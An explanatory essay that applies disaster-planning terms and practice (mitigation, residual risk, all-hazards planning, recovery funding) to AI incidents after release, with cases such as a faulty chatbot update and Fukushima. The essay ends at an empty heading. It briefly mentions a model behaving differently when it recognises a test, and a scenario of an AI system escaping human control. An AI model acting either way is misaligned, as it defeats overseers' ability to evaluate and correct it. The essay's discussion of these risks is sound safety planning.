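# Mitigation after the fact and prevention: disaster planning applied to unforeseeable AI incidents

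## What mitigation means in disaster planning and in AI

Disaster planning, or emergency management, is the work of reducing the harm that floods, earthquakes, industrial accidents and similar events do to people. Planners try to prevent such events or keep people out of their way. They also accept that some events will be unforeseen, and decide in advance who will do what after one happens. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem, because they test a model (the trained program at the core of an AI system) before releasing it, but the tests miss some faults that are discovered only once the public is using the product. It is an open question whether developers can plan their work after such an event as a separate stage, or whether that work is only failed prevention. The answer depends partly on the meaning of "mitigation", a word that disaster planners, AI developers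 and everyone else use differently.

In ordinary English, to mitigate a harm is to make it less severe, and the harm may already have happened. Contract law uses this sense when courts expect someone who has suffered a loss to take reasonable steps to keep it from growing. American disaster planners use the word to mean reducing future risk. FEMA, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, has defined hazard mitigation as "sustained action taken to reduce or eliminate long-term risk" to people and property, and its *Hazard Mitigation Assistance Grants* refers explicitly to risk "from future disasters". Raising a town's houses by a metre therefore meets FEMA's definition, even if the river never floods again. Pumping water out of a flooded cellar is mitigation only in the everyday sense.

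### The vocabulary of disaster planning

The closest thing to a common vocabulary comes from a United Nations working group of government experts. The group drew it up in 2016 to accompany the Sendai Framework, the UN's agreement on reducing disaster losses between 2015 and 2030. The main terms are below, in plain words, with a town on a river as the example.

| Term | Meaning | In the river town |
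|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A process, event or activity that could cause harm, whether or not it has yet done so | The river, which rises above its banks after heavy rain |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that make people or property more likely to suffer from a hazard | Single-storey houses; residents who cannot walk far |
| Prevention | Measures that stop a harmful event from happening or a risk from arising | A ban on building on the flood plain |
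| Mitigation | Measures that lessen the harm an event does or could do | Electrical sockets high on the wall |
| Preparedness | Capacities built before an event so that people can respond to it and recover from it | Boats, an evacuation plan, a yearly drill |
| Response | Action just before, during or straight after an event to save lives and meet basic needs | Rescue, shelter, drinking water |
| Recovery | Restoring or improving homes, health, livelihoods and services | Rebuilding houses, reopening the school |
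| Residual risk | The risk that remains when preventive measures are in place and working | A flood higher than the embankment |

Prevention and mitigation overlap. The UN gives an embankment that eliminates a flood risk as an example of prevention, while PreventionWeb's *Disaster risk reduction (DRR) and disaster risk management (DRM)*, an explainer from the UN's disaster office, lists flood defences under mitigation. Both can be right, because a wall removes the risk only if no likely flood could top it, and otherwise just reduces the damage.

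Timing does not distinguish mitigation from prevention either. The UN says that prevention can also take place during or after a disaster, for example by protecting the water supply from contamination so that a flood does not lead to an epidemic. It uses "prevention" to describe a measure's effect on a risk, regardless of when the measure is taken.

UNDRR's *Residual risk* (2017), an entry in the online glossary of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines residual risk as risk for which authorities must maintain their capacity for emergency response and recovery. For example, a town with a good embankment still needs boats in case it floods.

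The UN also divides risk management into three kinds. Prospective management keeps new risk from building up, as when a planning authority steers housing away from a river before anyone has built there. Corrective management reduces existing risk, for example by reinforcing an old hospital. Compensatory management, such as insurance, helps people withstand risk that nobody can effectively reduce. UNDRR's *Disaster risk management* also classes preparedness, response and recovery as compensatory, along with national contingency funds and social safety nets. Under this scheme, governments organise and pay for the means to act after a disaster before it happens, alongside their efforts to reduce the risk.

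### The four phases and where they came from

The American usage of "mitigation" grew out of a reform of the 1970s. Until then, according to Jackman and Beruvides in *Hazard Mitigation Planning in the United States*, the federal government had mostly reacted to disasters. In the 1950s it focused mainly on civil defence against enemy attack. Charities such as the Red Cross provided most disaster relief, and Congress passed special assistance acts as a last resort.

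From 1977 the US National Governors' Association argued for what it called comprehensive emergency management, a single system that would handle every kind of emergency, whether natural, man-made or military, and cover its whole course instead of the response alone. The association set out this proposal in May 1979 in *Comprehensive emergency management*, a guide for governors and their aides. The guide includes case histories from the states, but the outcomes in the cases of comprehensive management are hypothetical because most states had not yet adopted the practice. FEMA was created the same year and brought together functions that several federal departments had held.

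The governors' scheme has four phases, which Jackman and Beruvides set out from the 1979 text:

1. Mitigation: deciding what to do about a risk that somebody has found to exist, and carrying out a programme to reduce it.
2. Preparedness: writing a response plan, training the people who will respond, finding the critical resources and making agreements between agencies.
3. Response: giving emergency aid, making secondary damage less likely and easing the recovery to come.
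4. Recovery: bringing vital systems back to a minimum level, then supporting the community until life returns to normal.

Mitigation in this list begins with a known risk. So does the planning that FEMA asks of states and towns, which starts with the natural hazards common in the area, according to FEMA's *Hazard Mitigation Planning*. Mitigation in this sense does not cover an event that nobody had thought of, at least the first time it happens, so any protection against it must come from the other three phases.

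Not every source divides emergency management into four phases. The Council of State Governments' *The States and Natural Hazards* (1979), published three months after the governors' guide, has three stages (response, mitigation and recovery) and splits recovery into short-range and long-range parts. FEMA's *Five Key Areas of Emergency Management* has prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. *The Four Phases of Emergency Management*, a plain-language summary, includes prevention in mitigation. It also counts buying flood insurance as mitigation, though the UN would call it compensatory. Researchers have criticised the phases on several grounds, and a paper on their origins, summarised in Vanderbilt University's *Completed Research Projects*, reports confusion over the terms among people who work with them.

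The phases also overlap. Jackman and Beruvides write that mitigation happens in every phase, is most visible during reconstruction, and is the hardest phase to give a beginning and an end. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) says that mitigation during recovery means rebuilding so that a similar event is less likely to have the same consequences.

Mitigation in FEMA's sense can take place after a disaster, but its purpose is to reduce the harm from future ones. After a flood, a homeowner might pump out the cellar to limit the harm from that flood, which is mitigation in the everyday sense, or raise the house to reduce the harm from the next flood, which is mitigation in FEMA's sense.

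### Three kinds of work after an event

Everything people do to lessen harm once an event has begun can be called after-the-fact mitigation. It has three parts. Harm limitation stops or reduces the damage while the event is still under way. Repair restores service and makes up for the losses of those harmed. Recurrence reduction follows the event and makes the next one less likely or less harmful. These correspond roughly to what the UN calls response, recovery, and "build back better", which means using reconstruction to leave a community more resilient than before. The three parts have different aims and usually need different people, and neither the UN nor FEMA groups them under a single heading.

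If the river tops the embankment at night, harm limitation starts at once and may last a few days. Firefighters evacuate the lowest streets, the electricity company cuts the power before water reaches the substations, volunteers lay sandbags around the hospital, and the water company isolates its wells to keep sewage out. None of this recovers what is already lost. The crews work to protect the houses that are still dry.

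Repair begins as soon as the water recedes and can take years. The town restores drinking water, finds temporary homes for displaced residents, reopens the school and clears the mud. Insurers pay claims, and a public fund may help people without insurance. Money can replace a kitchen and support a family whose father drowned, but it cannot make up for his death.

Recurrence reduction depends on what people have learned from the disaster. After a flood, surveyors find that the embankment gave way where a drain ran through it, and engineers rebuild that stretch. The council decides not to rebuild the lowest street and offers its residents plots uphill. In the UN's terms this work is corrective management, and it is also prospective where it prevents new houses by the river, although a disaster prompted both. It also competes with repair, because families want to go home quickly and the safest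 plan for their street may be to leave it empty.

### How AI models reach their users

The same three parts apply to AI, but who can carry them out depends on how people get access to the model. A deployed system is an AI system in use outside the team that built it. An AI incident is an event in which developing or using an AI system leads to harm. If somebody catches the fault before it causes harm, the event is a near miss.

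Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and anyone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Many developers keep the weights to themselves, so users never hold a copy of the model. When a user types a question into an app, the app sends the text to servers that the developer owns or rents. The model runs there, and the servers send back only the answer.

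There is often a business customer between the developer and the user. For example, a pharmacy chain might connect its app to the developer's model through a programming interface. A person who asks the pharmacy's assistant a question may not know whose model is answering, and the developer may not know who that person is or exactly what the pharmacy uses the model for. After an incident, the company that can change the model may well not be the one that can phone the patient.

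Developers often update the models on their servers. An update may change a model's weights, or only the standing instructions it receives with every conversation or the filters around it. Chatbot users generally receive updates automatically and may not notice them. Business customers can often stay with a particular version for a time, because a change in the model may disrupt a product they tested with the old one.

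This arrangement gives the developer a good deal of control after release. The developer can make a deployment correction, which means restricting, changing or withdrawing a model already in use. If an update introduced the problem, the correction may be a rollback, in which the developer replaces the faulty version with an earlier one.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and people run copies on their own machines. The developer can release an improved version and urge everyone to switch, but it cannot recall the old copies, which keep working as before.

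PreventionWeb points out that people cannot reduce the severity of a natural hazard, so they must work mainly on vulnerability and on exposure, meaning who and what is in the hazard's way. A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers has an option that flood planners lack, because it can switch the hazard off. Once the model's weights are public, the developer can no longer do this. Like a flood planner, it can still warn people, and others can strengthen whatever the model might damage.

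### A faulty update

In a hypothetical case, a developer updates its chatbot on a Monday. The new version makes errors with units of measurement, and its answers sometimes instruct parents to give a child ten times the correct dose of a medicine. Staff at a hospital notice the problem by Tuesday afternoon.

Harm limitation comes first. The developer blocks questions about doses within the hour and rolls the chatbot back that evening. It also tells its business customers, including the pharmacy chain, which moved to the new version on Monday and has to switch back in its own app. Because the rollback protects only people who ask from then on, the developer also issues a public warning to reach parents who have already read and written down the chatbot's advice. The warning may well save more children than the technical fix.

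Repair starts with restoring the answers about medicines that the developer had blocked. It also means finding the people who received a wrong dose. If the developer has kept records of the conversations, it can search them and write to its own users, but the pharmacy has to trace its customers itself. Somebody must then pay for treatment and compensate the families. Repair is harder here than after a flood, where the damage is visible and its location is known. A parent whose child fell ill on Monday night may never connect the illness with the chatbot.

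Engineers spend the following weeks on recurrence reduction. They add questions about doses to the tests that every new version must pass. They also decide to release future updates to one user in a hundred first and watch the results for some days before going further. These steps are after-the-fact mitigation for Monday's incident, but the test is also plainly prevention for the next update. Much of the argument over whether action after an incident is a separate stage concerns cases like this, which count as both.

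### How AI developers use the word

Writers on AI adopted the word "mitigation" without an agreed set of phases to go with it. The result can be seen in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), which collected 831 proposed mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025, including government guidance, a draft law and academic papers. It defines a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a ...". This is broader than the UN's definition, which covers only impact, and includes most of what the UN calls prevention.

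Testing and auditing was the largest of their 23 subcategories, with 127 entries. Monitoring after deployment had 50, or about 6 percent of the total. These figures show how wide a range of activities the word "mitigation" covers, but they don't measure how much attention the field gives to the time after release. Testing can happen before or after release, and the taxonomy does not yet separate the two. One of its broad categories, with 295 entries, combines incident handling with deployment and validation. The researchers also warn that the number of mentions reflects neither importance nor actual use.

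AI developers' safety documents tend to use "mitigations" more narrowly, mostly to mean safeguards added before release, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting who has access. A developer may report a model's test scores before and after mitigation, but both scores come from before the public had used the model.

The UN's terms would divide these safeguards into separate categories. Training a model to refuse is prevention when it stops the harmful event altogether. Capping the number of requests from one account is mitigation because it reduces the damage from misuse that gets past the refusals. Keeping records so that staff can later find the people affected is preparedness. A developer that calls all of them mitigations is using the word more loosely than the UN does, but the MIT definition allows it.

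People outside an AI company can misunderstand its claim to have mitigated a risk. Suppose a developer announces that it has mitigated the risk of its model helping criminals write malicious software. Its engineers mean that the model refuses such requests and that a filter catches most of those it fails to refuse. An official who knows the everyday sense of "mitigate" may think the company can contain the damage if a criminal succeeds anyway. The announcement could be accurate even if the company had nobody on call at night, no earlier version ready to restore and no list of the business customers it would need to warn.

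A similar mistake can happen with residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A developer deciding whether to release a system reasonably asks whether this risk is small enough to accept. For a disaster planner, it is the reason to maintain a rescue service. A company that asks only the developer's question can decide that the risk is acceptable without ever asking who would act if an incident occurred.

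## What makes an AI incident unforeseeable

If an AI developer could list every possible incident in advance, it could prevent most of them and would need little mitigation afterwards. The case for planning mitigation as a separate stage therefore depends on the claim that some incidents will surprise even a careful developer. People make that claim after almost every accident, often in their own defence, so "unforeseeable" needs a strict definition.

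### Kind, mechanism, timing and scale

An event is unforeseen if nobody responsible expected it, and unforeseeable if reasonable effort, with the knowledge of the time, would not have revealed it. Old emails and minutes can often show whether the people in charge expected an event. It is much harder to establish what they would have found if they had looked, and any answer involves a judgement about how much looking was reasonable, since the operator of a nuclear plant owes the public a longer search than the maker of a toaster does.

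Whether an incident could have been foreseen affects what to do next. A town that missed a danger a surveyor could have found should hire a surveyor. If no survey would have found the danger, the town will get more from boats and drills.

An event can also surprise people in one respect but not another. The table lists four respects, with the flood and the faulty chatbot update from the previous section as examples.

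| What people may fail to foresee | The river town | The chatbot update |
|---|---|---|
| Kind: what sort of event it is | A flood | Dangerous medical advice |
| Mechanism: the chain of causes behind it | Water works its way along a drain through the embankment | The new version confuses units of measurement |
| Timing: when it happens | Which night | Which update |
| Scale: how much harm it does | How many streets flood | How many parents follow the advice |

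The kind of incident is usually the easiest part to foresee, because there are few kinds of disaster and most have happened before. The mechanism is harder to foresee, because each kind can come about in countless ways. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason, taken from the sociologist Charles Perrow: designers who foresee a failure will probably redesign the system to rule it out. The mechanisms that remain in a well-run system are therefore mostly ones that nobody has worked out. This argument assumes that organisations fix the faults they know about, and many don't.

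Almost any accident can look foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on how precisely one describes its mechanism. Anyone could predict that water will find a weak point in an embankment, but predicting that it will follow one particular drain takes a survey. The level of detail that matters is the one at which somebody could have done something about the accident.

### The evidence before Fukushima

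On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant. The three reactors then running shut down automatically, but nuclear fuel produces heat long after shutdown and needs cooling. The earthquake also set off a tsunami that flooded the plant, destroying the seawater pumps and disabling some of the batteries and all but one of the working emergency diesel generators. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the fuel in all three reactors melted and the plant released radioactive material into the air and the sea.

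The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, had planned for a much smaller wave. In *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, Acton and Hibbs (2012) trace the original design figure of 3.1 metres to a tsunami that reached this coast from Chile in 1960. TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002, using a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. The 2011 wave was about 13 metres high just before landfall, and the main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea.

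Tsunamis were a known hazard in Japan. Acton and Hibbs cite a list of twelve tsunamis of more than 10 metres in and around the country since 1498. Closer to the Fukushima plant, researchers had found layers of sediment suggesting that a huge tsunami struck the region about once every thousand years. The most recent, the Jōgan tsunami, came in 869. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015) write in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that a 1974 catalogue already listed it, in reply to some people's argument after the accident that nobody had documented it until 2001, long after engineers had designed the plant. The catalogue came out slightly after the first reactor was built, but it refers to 19 studies of the tsunami published between 1868 and 1969.

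TEPCO's chronology records that in 2008 it received a draft paper on the Jōgan tsunami and made preliminary calculations, which reportedly indicated that a 9-metre wave could run up the slope to more than 15 metres. The company doubted the simulations and intended to pursue them with the Society of Civil Engineers, but apparently never did. It told the regulator about the calculations on 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake. By one account, it also searched the area for tsunami sediment and found none. A seismologist on the investigating committee later said that this was to be expected, because a high cliff had stood on the site until TEPCO cut it down to build the plant.

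The best evidence that reasonable effort could have protected Fukushima comes from Onagawa, a nuclear plant further up the coast. In 1968 its planners asked local people about past tsunamis and concluded that the likely maximum was about 3 metres. They also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, though they did not know how high the water had reached at the site, and they set the ground level at 14.8 metres. They left this wide margin because they knew they could not predict how large a tsunami might be. In 2011 waves of roughly the same height struck both plants, and Onagawa was almost undamaged.

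The scale also surprised seismologists. Two months before the disaster, a government-funded research body had repeated its forecast of a 99 percent chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake in the region within thirty years. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake releases nearly 180 times as much energy. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers later admitted that its engineers and researchers "were unable to estimate the scale" of what happened. Nobody could have predicted the day, but building an effective sea wall doesn't require knowing it.

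Synolakis and Kânoğlu write that nobody had imagined losing the generators and the batteries at Fukushima almost at once. But TEPCO could have foreseen that floodwater might disable its power supplies. A storm had flooded two reactors at Blayais in France in 1999, after which European operators strengthened their plants against flooding, and Japanese operators knew about it. TEPCO could have moved the generators uphill or into watertight rooms without predicting the details of the accident, which it could hardly have foreseen. At one reactor, for example, operators had been switching the emergency cooling on and off, as their procedures required, and it happened to be off when the power failed.

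In a foreword to its report on the Fukushima accident, the IAEA blames a widespread assumption in Japan that an accident of this size was "simply unthinkable". Whether it was legally foreseeable is still disputed. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court found that former TEPCO executives should have foreseen a massive tsunami, and ordered them to pay the company 13 trillion yen, about $90 billion. The Tokyo High Court reversed that ruling in June 2025 (Newsday, 2025). JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) reports that the lower court had called a 2002 government earthquake assessment "scientifically credible", while the High Court held that the assessment gave managers too little basis to act and that the tsunami was not foreseeable. The judges were deciding how firm a warning must be before executives are personally liable for ignoring it, and an engineer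 deciding where to put a generator can reasonably act on much weaker evidence.

Hindsight tends to make events look more predictable than they were, because people who know the outcome can pick out the one warning that came true from the many that did not. Acton and Hibbs acknowledge this problem and claim only that better practice "might" have revealed the danger. One safeguard is to count only evidence from before the event and to ask what other people did with the same evidence at the time. The Onagawa case meets both conditions, so it is more persuasive than a list of missed warnings.

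### A safe model and a new tool

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model that answers questions about heating systems. When a temperature reading is missing, the model assumes a normal value, a minor flaw that testers noticed and accepted. This does little harm in a chat, since the engineer who asked the question can see that the reading is missing. Eight months later, a programmer with no connection to the developer publishes a free tool that lets the model control boilers, and several thousand building managers install it. One night in January, the battery in a care home's temperature sensor runs out. The model assumes that the rooms are at 20 degrees and leaves the heating off, and by morning several residents are in hospital with hypothermia.

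The model in the care home was the same one that had passed its tests. The tool passed on its commands correctly, the boiler carried them out, and batteries are well known to run out. Kroll and colleagues draw on systems safety, a branch of engineering that treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its people and organisations. They stress that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. Nobody could have found the danger by examining the model alone, because it arose when someone connected the model to a boiler.

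The developer could have foreseen this kind of event, since people routinely connect models to equipment and automatic controls sometimes go wrong. But it could not have foreseen the mechanism, because the tool involved did not exist when the model was released. The timing depended on when a third party finished writing that tool, and the scale depended on how popular it became.

Foreseeability also depends on who is looking and when. The programmer who wrote the tool could have tried it with a missing reading and found the fault in an afternoon. The developer could have done the same once the tool was public. A developer that tests a model thoroughly and then stops monitoring it can't call everything that happens later unforeseeable.

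*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal for how developers should respond to incidents, describes a similar scenario. After a long period of safe use, a company raises the number of requests that customers may send its model each hour. The old limit had been stopping experimental agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, a few minutes into every hour. The agents now become practical, startups sell them to the public, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company has not predicted any of this, but it has a plan for cases where users stretch the model's abilities in dangerous ways, however they do it, so it can restore the limit quickly.

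### Why some incidents will escape testing

The heating case is one instance of a more general argument, which has four premises:

1. Tests sample only a small part of the ways in which people will use a model.
2. People extend models and combine them with other systems after release.
3. Some harms build up slowly.
4. A model may behave differently when someone is testing it.

Therefore, some AI incidents will escape any testing before release.

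Testing can miss dangerous answers that are rare per prompt but frequent in daily use. Suppose testers try *n* prompts drawn at random from real use and see no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. The testers can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. If they tried 100,000 prompts, the rate could still be 3 in 100,000, and a chatbot that answers 100 million prompts a day would then give 3,000 dangerous answers daily. The uncertainty is greater in practice, because testers cannot randomly sample uses that people have not yet invented.

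Targeted testing is better than random sampling for finding kinds of harm that somebody has already thought of. Engineers work out the heaviest load a bridge must carry and test for that, rather than sending random lorries over it, and AI developers can likewise concentrate on the worst things a model might do. This approach helps less with an unknown mechanism, because testers can only aim at what they can describe. No one would have listed a missing temperature reading among the worst things a model might encounter.

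For the second premise, O'Brien and colleagues point to the speed of change. Developing a base model takes months, but outsiders can find new ways to extend it much faster, for instance by giving it tools or better automatic prompts. This supports a narrower version of the premise, that a developer cannot test all the tools people will build. Developers can predict that people will extend a model, so they can test it with existing tools and some that they can imagine, or restrict what customers may connect to it. O'Brien and colleagues also mention the risk from small updates that nobody has assessed, but a developer that skips those assessments is responsible for that risk.

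A test can end before a slow harm appears. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of job losses that gradually leave a critical industry more vulnerable. But people also have more time to notice a slow harm. Dai and colleagues found in 2026 that talk of attachment and emotional dependence on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT had risen sharply almost six months before journalists broke the story. No test before release would have lasted long enough to show this trend, but anyone reading the forum could have seen it. The third premise therefore supports the conclusion about testing, but it gives little reason to expect slow harms to come as a complete surprise.

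The fourth premise weakens the evidence from good test results, because a model that can recognise a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Developers can make tests look more like ordinary use. They can also compare test results with what the model does after release, but only if they are still monitoring it.

The first two premises are enough to show that some incidents will escape testing before release. That does not make those incidents unforeseeable, because reasonable effort includes more than tests. A developer can also read complaints, follow what outsiders are building, and consult people who know its customers' trades, such as a heating engineer, who might have asked about dead sensors.

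### When "unforeseeable" is an excuse

Kroll and colleagues write that the hazards behind Chernobyl, Bhopal, Fukushima and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger "were well-known beforehand but not acted upon", for social, political and economic reasons. They consider it a misconception that famous disasters were freak accidents in systems too complex for anyone to understand. Before Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the rubber seals in its rockets could fail in the cold, but this knowledge was scattered across many teams, and NASA had grown used to warning signs.

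They also describe a health-care model in the United States that selected patients for extra care by using the cost of their past treatment as a measure of how ill they were. Because of inequalities in American society, Black patients spent less on health care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers were explicitly worried about bias but still missed it. By the definitions used here, the harm was unforeseen but hardly unforeseeable, since anyone who knew how unequal health spending was could have questioned the choice of measure.

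If Kroll and colleagues are right about most disasters, calling an incident unforeseeable lets a developer off too easily, because it treats a failure to look for the danger, or to act on what somebody found, as bad luck. However, their list of famous disasters can't show how common such failures are, because investigators search a famous disaster for warnings with unusual care, and nobody searches the files of plants where nothing went wrong in the same way. A fair compromise is to put the burden of proof on the developer. If it says that reasonable effort would not have revealed a danger, it should be able to show its effort in records made before the incident, including the warnings it received and what it did about them.

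### Normal accidents and their critics

Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) makes the best-known argument that some accidents are unavoidable. He wrote it partly in response to the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He called an accident "normal" if it results from the way a system is built, however rarely it happens.

The theory concerns systems with two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little spare time or capacity to intervene. A university is complex but has plenty of slack, so a room-booking error can wait a few days to be fixed. On a simple production line, a fault may spread quickly, but its source is easy to see. When a system has both properties, small failures can combine in ways operators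 do not understand, and the damage spreads before they can work out what is happening.

Reorganising the work does not necessarily help. According to *Normal Accidents*, as summarised in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), decentralising an organisation loosens the coupling but adds complexity, while centralising it reduces complexity but tightens the coupling. Extra safety devices can also make matters worse, since each is another part that may interact with the rest.

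Several writers have applied the theory to AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an argument by Matthijs Maas that AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are complex, opaque and fast, and because their designers have competing aims and are racing one another. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that people are connecting AI agents to infrastructure that was already complex enough to have normal accidents. He concludes that we should assume such accidents will happen, and that countries able to manage them may gain a strategic advantage. People who accept the theory can still work on prevention. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* lists ways to make normal accidents less likely, such as slowing down the interactions between systems, limiting their autonomy and keeping AI out of some important functions.

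The main opposition came from Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators, who studied organisations that run dangerous technology and mostly avoid accidents. In their account, such high-reliability organisations treat small errors as signs of larger ones and let the person who knows most take charge in an emergency, regardless of rank. Dietterich (2018) applies this to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, arguing that where errors could be catastrophic, the people and the AI system together must work as a high-reliability organisation.

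The dispute is hard to settle with evidence. Perrow claims that an accident is inevitable but gives no date, so no run of safe years can refute him. His opponents chose to study organisations with good records, which may partly reflect luck. Their approach also relies on staff who know their system intimately, which is difficult if the developer replaces the model every few months.

Perrow did not think that most famous disasters were normal accidents. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the 1999 edition of his book attributes Bhopal, Challenger and Chernobyl to serious failures of management. Fukushima seems to belong with them, since its decisive weakness was that its generators were in a place that could flood. Normal accidents may therefore be fairly rare, and a developer that claims its incident was one should have to argue for it.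 Both schools still expect surprises, since the high-reliability researchers admire organisations that can recover from errors, and organisations would not need that ability if they could foresee everything.

### Preparing without knowing the mechanism

People can prepare for an event without knowing how it will happen. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) borrow from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for events "despite uncertainty about their exact nature or timing". They imagine three emergencies: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign power steals a model's weights, and users bypass a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they ask how the US government would notice and what it would do. They do not expect reality to match the details of these scenarios, but they want the exercise to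 produce plans, drills and clear responsibilities that would still be useful if events took another course.

More than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. A similar meeting the year before had sorted the research into three areas: assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them after release. In 2026 the participants added a fourth, societal resilience, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. They agreed that the most advanced AI will probably cause some incidents even with safeguards, and that society must be able to absorb them, recover and adapt. They concede that preparing for unknown incidents is difficult. They also say that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years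 how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone were not enough to avoid them.

Much of the proposed work on resilience concerns dangers that people have already named, such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and deepfakes. Stronger defences against these would help if a known danger arose in a new way, but not if the event were of a new kind. Two of the proposals are more general. Shared systems for reporting incidents would let companies learn from incidents that others didn't expect, and institutions that can recover from disruption would be useful whatever the cause.

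## How disaster planners prepare for events they cannot predict

Disaster planners can identify most of the work a disaster will require, even though they cannot list every event that might strike a town. Residents will need a warning, somebody will have to take charge, and some people will need to evacuate and find shelter. Planners build the capacity for this work in advance and decide how the community will rebuild. In the United States, they can also use federal money released after one disaster to protect against the next. Some of these techniques depend more on prediction than others, and those would be less useful against an event nobody has thought of.

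### All-hazards planning

All-hazards planning means planning around tasks that many kinds of emergency share, instead of writing a separate plan for each cause. FEMA's *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), a guide for state and local planners, gives the example of floods, wildfires and chemical spills, which may all lead a local government to order an evacuation and open shelters. The hazards differ in how fast they arrive and how large an area they affect, but the general work of moving and housing people is the same.

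Planners start by listing the common tasks. For each task they decide who is responsible and what that person would need, then compare this with what the town has. They fill the gaps by buying equipment, training people or making agreements with neighbouring towns, and they hold exercises to find out whether the arrangements work. In the river town from the earlier sections, the result might look like this:

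| Task | What the town builds in advance | What somebody must decide on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Sirens, phone alerts, draft messages in the languages residents speak | What the danger is and whom it threatens |
| Command | A named person in charge, deputies, an operations room | Which agencies to call in |
| Communication | Radios that connect the police, fire service and hospital | What to tell the public |
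| Evacuation | Buses, drivers, a list of residents who need help | Which streets to empty, and in which direction |
| Shelter | Agreements with schools, beds, food, room for pets | Which buildings are safe to use |

Suppose a lorry carrying chlorine overturns in the town, which has mostly worried about floods. The sirens, radios and buses are as useful as they are in a flood, but the decisions in the right-hand column are different. The safe direction now depends on the wind, so a town with only a flood plan might send its buses into the gas. Some residents may be better off indoors with the windows shut.

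Much of the most useful preparation involves learning about the residents rather than the hazard. FEMA advises planners to profile their community. They need to know how many residents own cars, because those who don't will need buses, and how many have pets, because some people won't go to a shelter that turns their pets away. This information is useful in nearly any evacuation, so planners can gather it without knowing what the disaster will be.

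All-hazards planning still includes some prediction. A plan usually has a base plan for the common tasks and annexes for particular hazards, such as droughts, tsunamis and cyberattacks. Planners write the annexes by working through scenarios. If something happens that no annex covers, a town can still use the base plan. Planners write the base plan over weeks or months, and when an emergency comes, they turn it into a plan for that incident by replacing their assumptions with facts. FEMA stresses that plans are "not scripts to be followed to the letter".

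Planners draw the list of common tasks from emergencies they already know, so a strange enough event may call for a task that is not on the list, or make a standard task harmful. For example, sheltering people in a crowded school gymnasium can protect them from a flood but spread disease in a pandemic. Planners who use this method therefore assume that a new event will have consequences similar to those of past ones, even if its cause is unfamiliar. Nobody can guarantee this, but it is often true because very different causes can cut the power or make people homeless.

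### Recovery planning before a disaster

After a disaster, homeowners may start repairs within days, while a council needs months to decide whether anyone should live on their street. If the council has decided nothing beforehand, the homeowners in effect make that decision by rebuilding. Planners try to avoid this by deciding before a disaster who will be in charge, what comes first and how rebuilding will be regulated.

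Planners first decide who will lead the recovery, what that person may do without another vote, and when those powers end. American states give their governors similar authority. A governor's emergency declaration can release state funds, relax purchasing rules and allow other states to send help, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding State Capacity for Emergency Management* (2026). In Arkansas, for example, the governor can spend money from a dedicated disaster fund by executive order.

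Planners set priorities next, because a town can't restore everything at once. FEMA recommends starting with what it calls community lifelines, the services that allow the rest of society to function. The order depends partly on how these services rely on one another. If the water company's pumps run on mains electricity, for instance, the town will want to restore power to them before the library.

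A council can also adopt rebuilding rules that take effect only after a disaster. The National Flood Insurance Program, the federal program that insures most American homes with flood cover, depends on such rules. Towns that join must adopt minimum standards for building on flood plains. If a flood substantially damages an older house, the owner has to rebuild it to the current standard, even if the original house was exempt. *Mitigation and Multiple Loss Properties* (Horn, 2026), testimony to a congressional committee, explains that the insurance can pay up to $30,000 towards the extra cost, though raising an existing house generally costs more. Because the rule is adopted before the flood, officials don't have to argue with a homeless family about whether to rebuild higher.

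Somebody must also pay for the recovery. The federal government covers at least 75 percent of the cost of eligible repairs to public buildings and infrastructure, and states differ in how much of the rest they pay. The Congressional Research Service reports that eight states pay all of it and sixteen pay none. In those sixteen, the local government or other body that carries out the repairs must pay the remainder, so it should find this out before a disaster.

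Decisions about authority, priorities and payment are useful after almost any disaster that destroys buildings. Rebuilding rules depend more on the hazard, since raising a house protects it from floods but does little against fire. The rules can also prove wrong if the disaster changes the facts, for instance by moving a river. For an unknown hazard, a town can decide in advance who will write the new rules and how quickly, but it has to leave their content until after the disaster.

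### From a disaster declaration to a mitigation project

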